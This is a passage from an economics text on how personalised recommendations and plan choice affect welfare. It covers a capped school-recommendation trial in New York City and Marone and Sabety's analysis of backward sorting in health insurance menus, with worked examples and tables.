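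The zero gain from rankings also depends on every item being taken. With twice as many items as agents, a ranking would help agents avoid the worse half and raise the average quality they receive by about 0.8σ_q. The result also assumes that everyone values quality equally. In the earlier example of electricity rationing, sorting raised welfare because some customers valued a reliable supply more than others.

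Besbes and colleagues find that when sellers set prices, buyers keep the gains from personalised recommendations if there are more items than buyers. Otherwise, sellers take nearly all of the gains.

### Recommending schools without crowding them

Personalised recommendations can still cause crowding if they send too many people to the same places. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* for New York City high schools, where students rank programmes and a central algorithm assigns places. They recommended nearby, high-performing programmes to every student whose predicted chance of admission was at least 99%. When many students followed this advice, acceptance rates fell sharply. The students with the fewest good programmes nearby suffered most.

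Their solution is to limit how many students receive a recommendation for each programme, using simulated admissions to set the limits. They tested it in a randomised trial in 2025–26. Of the 444 students who received recommendations, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme. Among 822 students in the control group, 10.5% applied to a programme that the system would have recommended to them. In the group that received recommendations, 5.6% got a place in such a programme, compared with 3.3% in the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. No student who received recommendations was rejected by a recommended programme.

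The absence of rejections is only weak evidence that the limits work, since a trial with 444 students in a city with over 900 programmes might have caused little crowding even without them. More than half of the recommended programmes had had more applicants than places the year before, so some of the gains probably came at other students' expense. The trial didn't measure what happened to students who missed out on the places its participants took.

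### Shared costs in health insurance

In health insurance, one household's choice can affect others even if nothing is scarce. When a household moves to a more generous plan, the plan pays bills that the household would otherwise have paid, and other people cover them through premiums or taxes. In the earlier quantity example, charging each option's production cost led agents to choose efficiently. A premium that is the same for everyone can't do this, because a plan's cost depends on who joins it.

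Marone and Sabety (2021), in *Should There Be Vertical Choice in Health Insurance Markets?*, ask when a regulator should offer plans that differ in generosity. More generous coverage benefits society by protecting households from risk, but it also leads them to use some care that is worth less to them than it costs to provide. A household's willingness to pay for more generous coverage also includes the bills it expects to pass on to others, which are a transfer and add nothing to total welfare.

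In one example, a household pays the first $10,000 of its bills each year under a basic plan and the first $2,500 under a generous one. A sick household is certain to have bills of $30,000. A healthy household has a 10% chance of a $9,000 bill, and in that case the generous plan would lead it to use another $1,000 of care that it values at $500. The healthy household is also willing to pay $350 for the reduction in risk. The table shows the yearly effect of moving each household from the basic plan to the generous one.

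| | Healthy household | Sick household |
|---|---|---|
| Bills passed on to the plan | $650 | $7,500 |
| Value of extra care to the household | $50 | $0 |
| Value of protection from risk | $350 | $0 |
| Willingness to pay | $1,050 | $7,500 |
| Cost to the plan, including extra care | $750 | $7,500 |
| Gain in total welfare | $300 | $0 |

If the generous plan costs $3,000 more than the basic one, only the sick household takes it, and total welfare doesn't change. Putting both households in the generous plan raises welfare by $300. No premium would lead only the healthy household to choose the generous plan.

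Marone and Sabety call this *backward sorting*, and show that offering a choice is efficient only if households willing to pay more also have a higher efficient level of coverage. Suppose instead that the welfare gain from the generous plan falls as willingness to pay rises, and consider the household that is indifferent between the two plans at the current premium. If moving it to the generous plan would raise welfare, so would moving everyone willing to pay less, and the regulator should put everybody in that plan. If it would not, neither would moving anyone willing to pay more, and the regulator should offer only the basic plan.

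### How much a choice of coverage is worth

To see which case applies in practice, Marone and Sabety used Abaluck and Gruber's data on school employees in Oregon. They estimated each household's health risks, its risk aversion and how much more care it uses when care is cheaper. The households willing to pay most for coverage were mainly the sickest. Those in the top fifth had a 65% chance of needing more than $10,000 of care in a year, so they faced little uncertainty about what they would pay under any of the plans considered.

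The researchers compared five plans, ranging from one with a $10,000 deductible to full coverage. The best menu contains only one of them, which has a $1,125 deductible and caps what a household pays at $2,500 a year. The table shows yearly welfare per household, compared with putting everyone in the plan with the $10,000 deductible.

| Arrangement | Welfare gain |
|---|---|
| Each household in its most efficient plan | $1,542 |
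| Best single plan | $1,514 |
| Full coverage for everyone | $1,410 |
| Choice of five plans, priced so that each attracts some households | $1,227 |
| Competitive market with the $10,000 plan as the minimum | $0 |

Personalisation is therefore worth only $28 a year, even though a quarter of households would ideally have a different plan. A menu achieves none of this gain, but adjusting premiums for age and whether a household has children would recover $11 of it.

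The five-plan menu does $287 worse than the best single plan. (Marone and Sabety give this difference as $315 in their text, but in their table $315 is the shortfall from full information.) In the competitive market, each plan's premium has to cover the costs of the people who choose it. The more generous plans attract the sickest households, so their premiums rise until everyone ends up with the minimum plan.

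A choice between more similar plans does slightly better. When the researchers allowed 20 plans between the middle one of the five and full coverage, the best menu contained four of them and was worth only $5 a year more than the best single plan. When they doubled or halved key estimates, the gain from choice never exceeded $16 a year. These calculations leave out the mistakes people make when choosing and the cost of running additional plans, either of which could easily outweigh such gains.

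Choice would be more useful if differences in willingness to pay came mainly from risk aversion, because the households that wanted more coverage would then benefit most from protection. Offering a choice would probably also be efficient if premiums had to cover the full cost of the system. Marone and Sabety instead let the regulator offer the best plan free and fund it through taxes, which keeps everyone insured. They also assume that people would buy the right amount of care without insurance, so their estimates overstate waste if high prices lead uninsured people to skip care worth more than it costs to provide.

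A single plan also redistributes money to sicker and larger households, which do best under it. Healthier and smaller households do better with a choice, because they can take a cheap plan and contribute less to other people's bills. Marone and Sabety suggest this may be one reason employers keep offering a choice.

*Health insurance menu design for large employers* (2023), by Kate Ho and Robin Lee, reaches a similar conclusion about the level of coverage, but finds that choice can be more useful when an employer combines different levels of coverage with differences in some other feature, such as which insurer runs the plan. The gains are meaningful only if the households that prefer that feature tend to be those for whom the plan's level of coverage is efficient.
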